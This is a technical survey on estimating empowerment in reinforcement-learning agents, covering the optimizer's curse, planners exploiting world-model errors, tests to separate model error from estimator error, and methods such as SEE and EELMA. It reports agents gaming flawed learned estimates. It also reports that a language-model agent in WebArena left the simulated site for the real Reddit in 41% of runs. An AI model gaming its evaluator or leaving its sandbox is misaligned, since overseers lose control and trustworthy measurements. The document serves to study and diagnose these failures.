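The bicycle agent compared only five states at each step. An agent that compares more states is more likely to find one whose empowerment it badly overestimates. Suppose 100 states have the same true empowerment, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The highest of the 100 estimates is then about 1.25 nats too high on average. With 10 states the excess is 0.77 nats, and with 10,000 it is 1.93.

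Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as roughly σ√(2 ln N) for independent Gaussian errors, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and N is the number of options. An error shared by all the options doesn't affect the choice, so σ measures only the part of the error that varies between them.

The agent also tends to choose the wrong state. Suppose 99 of the states are corners of the grid and one is an open cell with 0.511 nats more empowerment than a corner. With the same errors as before, the open cell gets the highest estimate only about 9% of the time.

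A lower bound does not solve this problem, because its guarantee applies to a state fixed in advance and not to one chosen for its high estimate. If estimates are 0.5 nats too low on average, with the same spread, the highest estimate among 100 equally empowered states is still 0.75 nats too high.

The problem is worse when errors are uneven. Suppose the agent knows 90 states well, with errors of 0.1 nats, and 10 states badly, with errors of 1 nat. If all 100 have the same true empowerment, the highest estimate belongs to one of the 10 badly known states more than 99% of the time. If the error comes from sampling and the estimator draws fresh samples at every step, the agent will favour a different state next time, but an error in the learned model stays in the same place, so the agent can return to it.

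### How search finds errors

Suppose 1% of states have badly inflated estimates. An agent that wanders at random spends about 1% of its time in them, but one that can plan a route to any of 100 states has a 63% chance that at least one of them is inflated. With 1,000 states, it is almost certain to find one. It can then stay there, and with a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.5 nats per step adds 50 nats to its discounted return.

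An agent that follows gradients reaches errors even faster. Suppose it describes its state with 100 numbers, and the error in its estimate rises by 0.05 nats for each unit increase in any of them. A step of length one in a random direction typically changes the error by about 0.05 nats. A step of the same length along the error's gradient raises it by 0.5 nats, because the 100 small slopes add up. Ten random steps typically change the error by 0.16 nats, while ten gradient steps raise it by 5. In practice the agent follows the gradient of the whole estimate, which includes real control, so it moves towards higher error only to the extent that the error is steep compared with the differences in real control.

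Recent planning experiments show the same effect, although they use the predicted distance to a goal instead of empowerment. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a planner that searches with the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 action sequences at random, predicts the outcome of each, keeps the 30 best and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those. They executed the planner's current plan after every round. With the world model DINO-WM, in a task where an agent must pass through a door in a wall, the plan succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The model's predicted distance to the goal fell throughout.

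In 7 of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Keeping actions within the range of the training data helped in the wall task but made no difference when a robot arm moved a cube, because the arm's bad plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

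Jia and colleagues separated failures of this kind from cases where the planner never tried a good plan. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they scored DINO-WM's plans on both the real and the predicted outcomes. Scores based on real outcomes ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time, while scores based on predicted outcomes did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A search four times as large lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes with DINO-WM went from 45 to 43. With a second model, JEPA-WM, successes rose from 27 to 34, a difference that could be due to chance.

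They also deliberately degraded a model, DINO-WM, in a task where a pusher moves a T-shaped block. Originally, most failures happened because the search missed a plan that the model would have preferred. The model rated the failing plan at least as highly as a known solution in only 22% of failures. That share rose to 80% when they stored the model's predictor at 6-bit precision, and to 100% at 3 bits. The tasks and the planner stayed the same, so the errors in the model caused the change.

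A model can be accurate on average and still mislead a planner. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that the planner keeps evaluating action sequences whose errors happen to make them look good, even if such errors are rare in the training data. A test on typical data would mostly miss these errors.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that if the agent can choose among all policies, including those that change over time, every learned model is exploitable unless the model and the environment rank all policies identically or one of them scores all policies equally. It also defines a relaxed version of exploitation and derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid it.

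The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but not that a search will find it or that the mistake will be large. It also assumes that the reward is the same in both models. The problem is harder for an agent that computes empowerment from its learned model, because an error in that model can make the agent wrong about both how to reach a state and how much reward the state gives.

Some planners exploit their models very little. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that uses gradients to improve its actions, looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Its predicted returns were close to the real ones on a task where it swings up a two-link pendulum. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared a gradient-based planner with several others. All predicted returns about 2 points too high, and the gradient-based one overestimated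 by at most a quarter of a point more than the rest. Much of that overestimation came from a value function that was optimistic by design.

Limiting the search also helps. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidate actions close to those of an already trained policy, which reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. Tian and colleagues instead train a small network on recorded data to infer the agent's actions from successive states. They apply it to the states that the model predicts and penalise plans whose actions do not match the inferred ones. Success on the wall task rose from 39% to 76%.

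That network is a decoder like the ones used to estimate empowerment, but it has learned only from real transitions. If an empowerment agent trains its decoder on imagined outcomes, the decoder learns to identify actions from the model's mistakes, and the check no longer works.

There is less direct evidence of an agent exploiting errors in learned empowerment. The closest example is the earlier experiment with simulated balls in a painted box, where the source of the error was unclear.

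### Errors that correct themselves and errors that last

An agent that goes to an overrated state can discover its mistake. In the example with 99 corners and one open cell, suppose a single visit corrects a state's estimate, and the agent always goes next to the state with the highest estimate. It visits the overrated corners one by one, and each estimate drops to its true value. It reaches the open cell unless that cell's initial estimate was below the corners' true value. The agent therefore finds the best state about 85% of the time, compared with 9% when it can choose only once.

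In the other 15% of cases, the agent never visits the open cell. An estimate that is too low keeps the agent away, so it never gets corrected. If all 100 states are equally empowered, about half start out overrated, and the agent corrects those. The rest stay underrated by 0.4 nats on average. The errors start out symmetric, but by the end the average estimate is 0.2 nats too low, and all the remaining errors are in states the agent no longer visits. An optimism bonus can send the agent back to those states.

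Visiting a state corrects an overestimate of its empowerment only if the agent keeps learning and its model can represent the truth. A model too smooth to represent walls will overestimate empowerment in a corner however often the agent bumps into them. Overestimates caused by memorised noise can also persist after many visits. In the earlier example with 125 action sequences and a screen of random static, one trial of each sequence gives a spurious estimate of 4.83 nats. After ten trials of each, the estimate is unchanged because every pattern of static has still followed only one sequence.

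Some visits also come too late. If the overrated state is a pit with no way out, the agent learns that it has no control there only after falling in.

Massari and colleagues recount a debate about whether empowerment gives an agent a reason to improve its model. An early view was that it does not, because maximising control is different from maximising information gain. Researchers later suggested that seeking control should also improve the model, because an agent cannot control its future observations without an accurate one.

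Their own results were mixed. In the world with three rooms, an agent rewarded for novelty solved the task after 330,000 frames on average, about half as many as their empowerment-inspired agent needed. In the corridor with a locked door, the novelty agent needed 280,000 frames, about a third more than the empowerment-inspired agent. The corrections in the example above suggest that both views can be right, because seeking high estimates corrects the model where it is too optimistic but not where it is too pessimistic.

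Mantiuk and colleagues trained image-based agents whose behaviour fits this account. In worlds without randomness, the agents rewarded for empowerment settled into what the paper calls a "comfort zone", near the starting point or far from walls and lava. In worlds with random changes, they kept moving. However, open areas do offer more control than cells next to a wall, so an agent with a perfect model might have settled in some of the same places.

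Choosing actions by empowerment also changes what the agent learns about its task. Kobayashi had a learned policy propose several actions and selected among them by their predicted one-step empowerment, with a setting that ranged from random to strictly greedy selection. Over 50 random seeds, greedier selection led to worse results when the task was to keep an initially balanced pole upright, and better results when a point had to find a goal. The final tests used the policy without the selection step, so the difference came from the training data that selection had produced. Kobayashi attributes it to exploration, which helps only when the agent has something to find. The experiment did not measure errors in the empowerment estimates.

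### Learning inside a fixed model

If an agent learns entirely in imagination, visiting an overrated state does not correct the estimate. In the earlier example of the randomly lit lamps, the model wrongly predicts that each button lights its own lamp. Imagined button presses never reveal the error, because the model also generates their outcomes. Similarly, if an agent plans from a fixed log of old data, the log may contain no trial of the action that the model gets wrong, and the agent cannot add one.

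Several recent systems therefore use real outcomes to correct the model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains a robot's policy inside a video model and adds the updated policy's real rollouts to the model's training data. This helps because a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. *OPINE-World* (2026) stops a plan as soon as a prediction fails, collects a few related examples and uses them to repair the model. Both methods collect data where the agent has chosen to go, so they mainly correct overestimates.

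*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) is the broadest test of empowerment rewards in a system of this kind. Keller and colleagues put 24 rewards into Dreamer, which learns its world model from real experience and trains its policy on imagined trajectories. The networks that calculate each reward also learn from real experience, but they score imagined states. Eleven of the rewards form a "competency" family, including four versions of empowerment and several ways of learning skills. After each agent had explored with its own reward, Keller and colleagues tested how useful its world model was for new tasks.

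Many of the competency rewards produced more useful models than random exploration when agents had direct readings of joint positions and speeds, but many gave no benefit in Crafter, where the agent had only images. On a ranking scale from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best, the four strongest competency rewards averaged 52.5 across six tests, while the four strongest curiosity rewards averaged 83.2. Keller and colleagues suspect that mutual information is hard to estimate from images.

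That explanation is plausible but untested, because the study never compared an estimate with the agent's true control. The versions of empowerment also measured control only one step ahead, so even an accurate estimate might not lead an agent to gather wood for a tool it will make much later. Keller and colleagues caution that one of their rewards, which tracks growth in estimated capacity, may increase without an increase in real controllability.

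They also measured what happens when policies pursuing ordinary task rewards keep training in a frozen model. In Crafter, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates in the model improved a policy's first attempt at the task. With 500,000 updates that gain had disappeared, and the agent adapted much less well when it returned to the real game. In a simulated walking task, more training in the model helped throughout. A policy can therefore train safely in a model that covers what the task requires, but in a more complicated world, long training can tie its behaviour to whatever the model happens to represent.

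### Training an agent to seek empowerment in large simulations

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues use an agent that has no forward world model, so its empowerment estimate doesn't rely on imagined outcomes. The agent acts in a simulator, and a classifier learns to recognise its skills from what happens there. The estimate can still be wrong, but the errors come from the classifier and the other networks that produce it.

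The method, Skills Estimate Empowerment or SEE, trains two policies. A navigation policy, which the paper calls the potential policy, moves the agent to states with high estimated empowerment. A skill policy then uses the control available there. Training repeats these steps:

1. The navigation policy acts for 100 steps.
2. The algorithm draws a random skill code, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps in the robot tasks and up to 900 in Crafter.
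3. The classifier learns to identify the code from a starting state and a later state.
4. The skill policy receives a higher reward the more confidently the classifier identifies its code.
5. Another network, the critic, learns to predict how much of this reward each skill will earn. Its average prediction for eight random codes is the estimated empowerment of a state, and the navigation policy receives that estimate as its reward.

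The switch in step 2 lets the agent correct its overestimates. If the critic overrates a state, the navigation policy goes there, the skills start from that state, and the classifier measures whether their outcomes differ. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes from the same starting state, the skills were still meaningful, but the navigation policy no longer reached the middle of an arena and did not consistently reach the blocks it was supposed to find. Its reward now depended on predictions for states where no skill had begun.

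The paper tested the method in the settings described earlier. The arena with the four-legged robot is called Ant when every variable counts and AntSoccer when only the ball's position counts. The task with the gripper and cubes is BuilderBench, and Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter. In Ant, the robot starts in one corner. Each run used 500 million simulated steps in Ant and AntSoccer, and 100 million in BuilderBench.

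The main results and those of the latent Gaussian-channel baseline come from five random seeds each. The other baseline, Mohamed and Rezende's method, was run with three seeds, as was each altered version of SEE.

The estimates and the agents' real abilities both rose during training. In Ant, the navigation policy moved the agent to the centre of the arena and kept it there, while the skills spread out in all directions. In AntSoccer, it took the agent to the ball, which the skills then kicked and dribbled to different places. The gripper moved behind the cubes. In Crafter, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode without receiving a reward for them. The best earlier result for exploration without task rewards was about 5.5 with the same amount of training.

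These measures do not depend on the classifier, so they show that an agent can maximise a learned estimate and become more capable, but not that the values in nats are accurate. The choice of variables probably also helped the agent, since many Crafter achievements involve collecting or making something that appears in the inventory.

Neither baseline did as well, and in Ant both barely moved. The latent Gaussian-channel method is the only one of the three with a learned forward model. In AntSoccer, it sometimes reached the ball and then kicked it into a corner, where the agent should have less control over it.

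Ji and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The method assumes that a sequence of 100 actions has a linear effect in its learned representation, which may be badly wrong for a robot kicking a ball. Stretching in the representation could also have inflated the value of the corner, or the agent may have had too little data from places where control was high. The implementation could also be at fault, because the published code lacked the version that learns a representation, and Ji and colleagues had to adapt the code to different inputs.

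Their version of Mohamed and Rezende's method was so unstable that they replaced negative estimates with zero before using them as rewards. This introduces its own upward bias. If true empowerment is zero and the estimate has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, replacing the negative values with zero raises the average estimate from zero to about 0.2 nats.

### Higher estimates, worse behaviour

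Ji and colleagues also changed parts of SEE one at a time. In several cases, the estimate and the agent's behaviour moved apart:

| Change to the method | Setting | Estimate | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More flexible classifier | Ant | Higher | Covered less ground and stayed farther from the centre |
| Classifier trained only from fresh starting states | Ant | High | Hardly moved |
| Classifier trained from any point during a skill | Crafter | Collapsed | Many achievements |
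| Reward never normalised | Crafter | Not an estimate of a lower bound | Most achievements, over 9 |

The standard classifier can recognise a skill only by the direction in which the agent's learned representation changes, while the more flexible one can use any pattern in the starting and later states. In AntSoccer, the agent with the flexible classifier moved the ball through 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training, compared with 539 for standard SEE, and its final skills barely moved the ball. According to Ji and colleagues, the flexible classifier fits the collected data so closely that the policies adapt to whatever it is sensitive to instead of spreading out.

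They warn that estimates from different versions are not directly comparable, because the versions differ in their objectives and regularisation. The higher estimate in Ant is therefore weak evidence about how many nats were spurious. Still, a designer who picked the version with the highest estimate would have picked the worse agent.

The next two rows of the table concern the starting states. Empowerment is defined from a given state, so the correct training examples for the classifier begin where the agent has just drawn a new skill code. Ji and colleagues call this the conditional version. This version gives the classifier few distinct starting states, and in Ant it overfitted to them. The policies learned small movements that the classifier could identify, and the estimate rose even though the robot hardly went anywhere.

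Some of these small movements may be real control. In a simulator without noise, a tiny change in a joint angle can reveal which skill the robot is using, and information in a continuous space has no upper limit. If that happened, the estimate was right, and the problem was the quantity being measured. But the classifier may have memorised its examples, in which case the control did not exist. The published results do not show which explanation is correct.

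The joint version instead lets any moment during a skill count as a starting state, which gives the classifier far more examples. But halfway through a skill, the agent's state often already shows which skill it is following. Suppose one skill takes the agent into the left room and another takes it into the right room, and both doors then lock. From that moment, the choice of skill no longer affects which room the agent is in, yet a classifier can identify the skill perfectly from the agent's position.

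The joint version worked better in Ant, but in Crafter its estimates collapsed while the agent still unlocked many achievements. This may be because the classifier had learned mostly from moments when the code was already visible and did badly at fresh starting states, where SEE calculates the reward.

The last row shows a conflict between measuring control and acquiring it. Normalisation is needed for a lower bound but discourages exploration. In Crafter, an agent whose rewards were normalised from the start unlocked far fewer achievements. SEE leaves out the normalising term for the first 30% of training, phases it in over the next 50% and applies it fully for the last 20%. This produced the largest estimates of the three schedules, but 7 to 8 achievements instead of more than 9. The schedule made little difference in the robot tasks.

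### What the remedies cost

To stop the classifier from relying on tiny movements, Ji and colleagues add random noise to the states while training it. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the ant tasks and 0.01 in the cube tasks, and the Crafter runs use none. A skill must change the state by more than the noise to be easy to recognise. Like any added noise, this makes precise control count for less, and someone has to choose the scale. In Ant the same noise applies to every variable, although an error of 0.05 may not matter equally for a joint angle and a position.

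The restricted classifier has a drawback too, because it can never recognise deliberately standing still as a skill. If the agent ends a skill where it began, its representation has not changed, and the classifier gives every code the same score, even if all the other skills lead elsewhere. The restriction keeps the lower bound valid but can loosen it, and the agent gives up some real options for an estimate that is harder to exploit.

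Training the classifier only on recent data can also lead it to underestimate empowerment in places the agent has not visited lately. In the ant tasks, the classifier learns from the last 3,334 episodes, or about 1.3 million steps, while the policies and critics can use 10 million. The smaller store holds fewer examples from those places, so the classifier can become worse at recognising skills there.

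The robot versions also relabel old experience to get more out of the data. When a skill produces an outcome that suits another skill better, training treats the trajectory as if the agent had been following that other skill. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias and makes some skills collapse into one another, but they found that it helped the method scale.

Relabelling can also bring back the selection problem from the start of this section. If two skills replace the buttons in the example of the randomly lit lamps, a classifier that is 90% sure of the matching skill has an average score of −0.511 nats on real outcomes, which correctly indicates that something is wrong. If training relabels every trajectory with the skill that matches the lamp, the average becomes 0.588 nats. The bias should be smaller in the robot tasks, where luck affects the outcome less.

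The Crafter version does not use relabelling, but the conditional classifier needs many fresh starting states. The algorithm supplies them by copying the simulated world at the moment of the switch and running new skills from the copy. For every step in the main game, it takes another 0.9 steps in copied worlds, and the reported training budget does not include these extra steps. A physical robot cannot copy its surroundings, so it would have to return to the same state each time or use a learned model to predict what would follow.

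## How to test whether an estimate reflects real control

A high estimate can come from real control, from a fault in the learned model or from a fault in the estimator, and the two faults need different repairs. A designer can measure each error separately in a world small enough to solve exactly, so it helps to start there and move to larger worlds once the method works.

### Exact answers in a small world

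On a grid with known rules, running the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on the real transition table gives true empowerment, and running it on the learned table gives model empowerment. The agent's own algorithm supplies the estimate. For each state, the model error is the difference between model and true empowerment, and the estimator error is the difference between the estimate and model empowerment.

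The designer should compare the rankings of states as well as their values. Take a room of 5 by 5 cells and a horizon of one step. The 9 interior cells have an empowerment of 1.609 nats, the 12 cells along the walls have 1.386, and the 4 corners have 1.099. A model that omits the walls gives 1.609 everywhere. Its average error is only 0.189 nats, but an agent that uses it can't distinguish a corner from the middle. An estimator that returned half the true value in every cell would have a much larger average error of 0.710 nats but still rank every cell correctly. Halving the values does little harm to an agent that only has to find the best cell, but it matters if the designer adds empowerment to another reward.

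Mohamed and Rezende judged their method mainly by where its highest empowerment estimate fell. The location matched the exact answer in all three test worlds: the centre of a large room, the centre of a cross-shaped room, and the area near both doors in a pair of rooms. Their method has no forward model, so the comparison measured only estimator error.

A high correlation with the true values does not guarantee a small error. Hashmani and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 for all eight estimators they tested, although the typical error of the worst was more than three times that of the best. Their data can also be used to test estimators when the agent sees images and there is no exact answer to compare against. They draw correlated Gaussian variables, whose mutual information can be calculated from a formula, and pass each one through an invertible image generator, which leaves the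 mutual information unchanged. They can spread the shared information over all the generator's inputs or concentrate it in one, so a designer can check whether an estimator's results depend on how the information is distributed. These tests involve no agent or world model, so they too measure only estimator error.

### Taking the control away

If the world ignores the agent's actions, true empowerment is zero, and the estimate should fall to about zero. To test this, a designer can disconnect the controls in a simulator and collect new data or, if only a log is available, shuffle the action labels among the recorded transitions.

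Shuffling actions works best when done only among transitions that start in the same state. Suppose the buttons do nothing, but the agent always presses the left one in the left room and the right one in the right room. An estimator that wrongly ignores the starting state returns ln 2, because the button predicts the room. Shuffling within each room exposes this fault because it preserves the link between button and room, whereas shuffling the whole log would break the link and let the faulty estimator pass. With continuous states, the agent rarely starts twice from exactly the same state, so disconnecting the controls is a cleaner test.

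Shuffling the action labels at different stages tests different parts of the method. The designer can first keep the learned model fixed, use it to generate outcomes, and shuffle the action labels before running the estimator. The estimate should then be zero even if the model is wrong, so any excess is estimator error. Next, the designer can shuffle the action labels in the real log, refit the model and repeat the whole calculation. If only this second test gives an estimate above zero, the model has learned chance patterns that are being counted as control.

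In the earlier example with 125 sequences, ten random outcomes and one trial of each sequence, the table gives 2.303 nats both before and after shuffling. A deterministic world could produce the same log, so failing the test means only that the log is too small to distinguish random outcomes from controlled ones, not that the agent lacks control.

Subtracting the shuffled value from the original one as a correction can remove real control from the estimate. Suppose each of two buttons reliably lights its own lamp, and the agent presses each twice. The estimate from the table is correct at 0.693 nats. A third of all shuffles also produce a perfect link, and the rest produce none, so the shuffled average is 0.231 nats. Subtracting it would leave 0.462 nats.

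An estimator that always returned zero would pass every null test, and so would a model that ignores the action. The designer therefore also needs a test case with known control, such as the two reliable lamps, where the estimate should be 0.693 nats. Null tests also fail to detect when a model leaves out walls. A model refitted to shuffled data learns that movement is random and gives an estimate of zero, even if the same model fitted to the real log predicts that the agent can pass through every wall.

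### Consistency checks without a known answer

Song and Ermon proposed three checks for cases where nobody knows the true information:

- **Independence.** If two variables are unrelated, the estimate should be zero.
- **Data processing.** Processing the variables cannot create information, so adding a processed copy of something already present should not change the estimate.
- **Additivity.** Two independent pairs with the same distribution should together carry twice the information of one.

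They tested these on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). One variable was an image and the other was its top few rows. For data processing, they supplied the image twice and added a second, shorter strip from the same image, which should not have changed the estimate. For additivity, they used two different images and the top rows of each, which should have doubled the estimate.

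| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Passed | Passed | Failed unless the strip was very short |
| MINE | Passed | Failed on MNIST | Failed unless the strip was very short |
| MINE with clipping | Passed | Passed | Failed unless the strip was very short |
| Separate generative models | Failed | Failed on CIFAR10 | Passed |

With taller strips, the three critic-based estimators gave nearly the same value for two images as for one. Song and Ermon suggest that a saturated training objective may be one cause. InfoNCE estimates also have a ceiling, so if the estimate for one image already reaches it, adding a second image can't raise the estimate.

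All three checks also apply to empowerment. Adding a blurred copy of the final image to the outcome should not change the estimate. An agent that controls one figure on each of two unconnected open grids should have an empowerment of 2 × 1.609 = 3.219 nats over one step. If the estimate stays near 1.6, the agent will undervalue situations in which it controls several things at once.

Passing these three checks is only a minimum requirement. An estimator that returned half the true information would pass them all. So would an exact calculation on a badly wrong model, because the checks don't compare the model with the world.

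### Imagination against reality

To test the model, the designer can run the same skills in the model and in the environment:

1. Choose a starting state and a fixed set of skills, preferably those the agent itself would use, since they are the ones most likely to exploit the model's errors.
2. Run every skill equally often in the model and in the environment.
3. Train one decoder on the imagined outcomes and another of the same design on an equal number of real outcomes.
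4. Score each decoder on new outcomes from its own source.

Accuracy converts into a guaranteed amount of information through Fano's inequality. For K equally likely skills and a decoder with error rate e,

$$I(Z;S') \;\geq\; \ln K - h(e) - e\ln(K-1), \qquad h(e) = -e\ln e-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

With eight skills and 60% accuracy in the real environment, the lower bound is 2.079 − 0.673 − 0.778 = 0.628 nats. The inequality follows from the Barber-Agakov bound. Assigning probability 0.6 to the decoder's best guess and dividing the remaining 0.4 equally among the other seven skills gives an average log score of 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln(0.4/7) = −1.451. Adding ln 8 gives 0.628.

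The guarantee depends on the true accuracy, which the designer can only estimate. With 200 test runs, a measured accuracy of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 53%, which would guarantee only 0.47 nats.

A decoder can have low accuracy even when the outcome carries a lot of information about the skill. Suppose eight skills lead to four rooms, two skills per room. No decoder can exceed 50% accuracy, and at that accuracy Fano's inequality guarantees only 0.413 nats. But the room always narrows the eight skills to two, so the information is ln 4 = 1.386 nats. If 60% were the best accuracy any decoder could reach, the information could still be as high as ln 8 − 2(0.4) ln 2 = 1.525 nats. If the decoder is just a poor one, the information could be as high as the full ln 8 = 2.079 nats.

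If the decoder trained on imagined outcomes reaches 95% accuracy, empowerment under the model is at least 1.784 nats. If the model were correct, both decoders would have learned from outcomes with the same distribution and scored about the same. A weak decoder design cannot fully explain the gap between their scores, because the same design succeeds on imagined outcomes.

The real outcomes might be harder to decode, for example because camera images contain shadows and clutter that the model smooths away. The designer can check this by giving the real decoder more data and a larger network. If its accuracy stays at 60%, the model is probably wrong. If 60% is the highest accuracy any decoder can reach, the model overstates the information these skills carry by at least 1.784 − 1.525 = 0.26 nats.

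It also helps to test each decoder on the other's outcomes. If each scores 95% on its own outcomes, but the one trained in imagination scores 5% on real ones, the model predicts the wrong result for each skill but still keeps the skills distinct, as with the wrongly assigned key in Genie 3. The empowerment estimate could therefore still be right. Higher accuracy in reality than in imagination indicates that the model misses control the agent really has.

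### Changing one setting at a time

Some faults show up only when the designer varies a setting, such as the noise scale, which is easy to change. Suppose an agent pushes an object with power 1, and the world adds noise with a variance of 0.01. If the designer adds further noise with variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the exact empowerment values are 0.344, 1.966 and 2.303 nats, and they level off at 2.308 as the added noise shrinks. A model that predicts no noise gives 0.347, 2.308 and 4.605 nats at the same settings, and its values keep rising. An estimate that never levels off reflects the designer's noise setting instead of any limit in the world. The designer should also check whether the highest-ranked state changes with the noise scale.

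When the agent has a learned model, a tester can vary two sample sizes. Drawing more imagined outcomes reduces only the estimator error, while collecting more real transitions can improve the model. If the estimate stays stable with more imagined outcomes but changes with more real transitions, the instability comes from the model.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* states that no accepted tests existed for detecting when neural estimators fail, and proposes a procedure for doing so. Like the earlier genetic-circuit paper, it repeats the estimate on smaller and smaller parts of the data, fits a line to the results, and extends that line to estimate the value for unlimited data. If the results do not follow a line, the procedure reports a failure instead of a number.

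In one test, pairs of distorted digit images shared only the identity of the digit, so the true mutual information was ln 10 = 2.303 nats. From 16,384 pairs, the procedure estimated about 2.17 ± 0.08 nats. The procedure works best when a few hidden variables account for all the dependence. With ten such variables behind 500-dimensional data, 256 samples were enough to recover the true value of 2.77 nats. With 100 or 500 hidden variables, the estimates were still well below that value even with about 100,000 samples. An agent that moves one ball through a cluttered scene is closer to the case with few hidden variables than an agent that slightly influences a hundred objects.

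In the same procedure, the designer enlarges the critic until the estimate stops rising. Decoders need a similar sweep because, as Karl and colleagues note, the bound is tight only if the decoder is flexible enough. The skills have to stay fixed during the sweep. Otherwise a larger decoder also changes what the agent does, and the designer cannot tell whether the decoder's size or the agent's behavior changed the estimate.

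Scores on training data are a poor guide here. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* reports experiments in which they rose smoothly past the true value, while scores on held-out data peaked and then collapsed. Its procedure stops training at the held-out peak and reports the training score at that point. A designer who needs a lower bound should instead use a score from held-out data that was not used to choose when to stop. With InfoNCE, an estimate can also plateau because it has reached a limit set by the batch size, so the test is worth repeating with a larger batch.

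Lengthening the horizon can reveal errors that build up over a rollout. If decoders do equally well in imagination and reality after one step but not after five, the one-step predictions may be accurate individually but go wrong when the agent chains them. If the estimate rises by the full ln 5 with every step on the open grid, the model is giving every action sequence its own endpoint.

All of these tests need several random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the order of its data. Rerunning the same seeds is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the result would change with different ones. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026), an audit of information estimates for protein language models, reports two rounds of InfoNCE runs with the same three seeds. Each seed gave an estimate with the same sign in both rounds, but the sign was not the same for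 all three seeds.

### Measuring behaviour directly

A designer can also measure how far the agent moves or how many objects it displaces. An agent cannot improve these measures by exploiting the classifier, and the same is true of the distances and achievement counts that Ji and colleagues tracked.

A robot that kicks a ball at random can send it all over an arena without being able to choose where it lands. To test for control, the designer can run each skill many times and compare the differences between skills with the variation within each one. If eight skills put the ball in eight places a metre apart, with a scatter of ten centimetres, the robot has useful control. If every skill instead sends the ball five metres in a random direction, the robot moves it further but controls it less. Because the comparison is in metres, it also shows when control is real but too fine to matter.

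Checking an estimate against distance to a landmark gives even weaker evidence, because it requires already knowing that control is high near the landmark. That is a safe assumption for a ball when only control over the ball counts, but it is rarely safe for a website.

### EELMA and language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied the idea to agents that read text and reply with actions, such as clicking a link. They propose empowerment as a way to evaluate such agents without writing tasks for them. Their method, EELMA, takes an observation o, the action a and an observation o₊ from a random later time. A pretrained text encoder turns each into a short vector. EELMA then trains two InfoNCE scores, one that predicts the later observation from the current observation alone and one that also uses the action, and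 subtracts:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[T(o,a,o_+) - T(o,o_+)\big]$$

Because the mismatched pairs come from other trajectories, the estimate would normally include information about the starting state as if it were control. Both scores contain that information, so subtracting one from the other should remove it. The difference estimates effective empowerment, not potential empowerment.

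Song and colleagues point out that each score can include an extra term that does not cancel in the subtraction, and they expect these terms to vanish with very large batches and perfect training. But the InfoNCE loss does not determine these terms, because adding a constant to every score for a given observation and action changes the estimate but not the loss. The raw classifier scores in some skill-learning methods have the same problem. The design of the networks limits such shifts but does not rule them out. EELMA's estimate is therefore not a lower bound, and it can be negative. A null test with shuffled actions would show how far its zero point has moved.

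#### The comparison with counting

Song and colleagues checked EELMA against a count-based estimate in a small grid world and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. They found rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 between the two estimates, then had a language model reword the observations. The count-based method's errors rose to 0.302 bits in the grid world and 0.438 bits in the puzzle, because it treats every wording as a new state. EELMA's errors were 0.048 and 0.127 bits.

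In an appendix test with reworded observations, EELMA's average for the puzzle fell to 0.025, against a reference of 0.295. That gap is larger than the reported error of 0.127 bits, so the gap and the error cannot describe the same states with the same weights.

The reference has its own finite-sample bias. One example state in the paper has 15 recorded visits, four actions and three next states. The approximation for count tables gives a bias of (3 × 2)/(2 × 15) = 0.2 nats, or 0.29 bits, more than the reference's average of 0.134 for the grid. The formula is only a rough guide here, because moves in the game are deterministic and chance enters through the agent's later choices. Still, this bias is larger in rarely visited states, so it could distort the ranking as well as the values. Since the rules of both games are known, a better reference would come from restarting the game many times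 from the same state, trying each action and counting the results.

#### Does success establish control?

In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, EELMA's estimates rose with task reward in three of the four domains, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. Pooling all 16 combinations of model and domain lowers the correlation to 0.39. Unrelated quantities would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. The strongest of the simpler measures, the variety of states visited, reached 0.16.

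One exception was the shopping domain, where reward hardly changed with empowerment, possibly because the tasks depended on reasoning about prices. Another was Qwen2.5-32B on the Reddit tasks, which had a fairly high estimate despite failing most of them. It left the simulated site in 41% of its runs, often for the real Reddit. In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, smaller models had higher estimates than larger ones because they made up invalid commands and received varied error messages. Those estimates may still reflect real control, since the agent's actions determine which error message appears, but this kind of control isn't useful.

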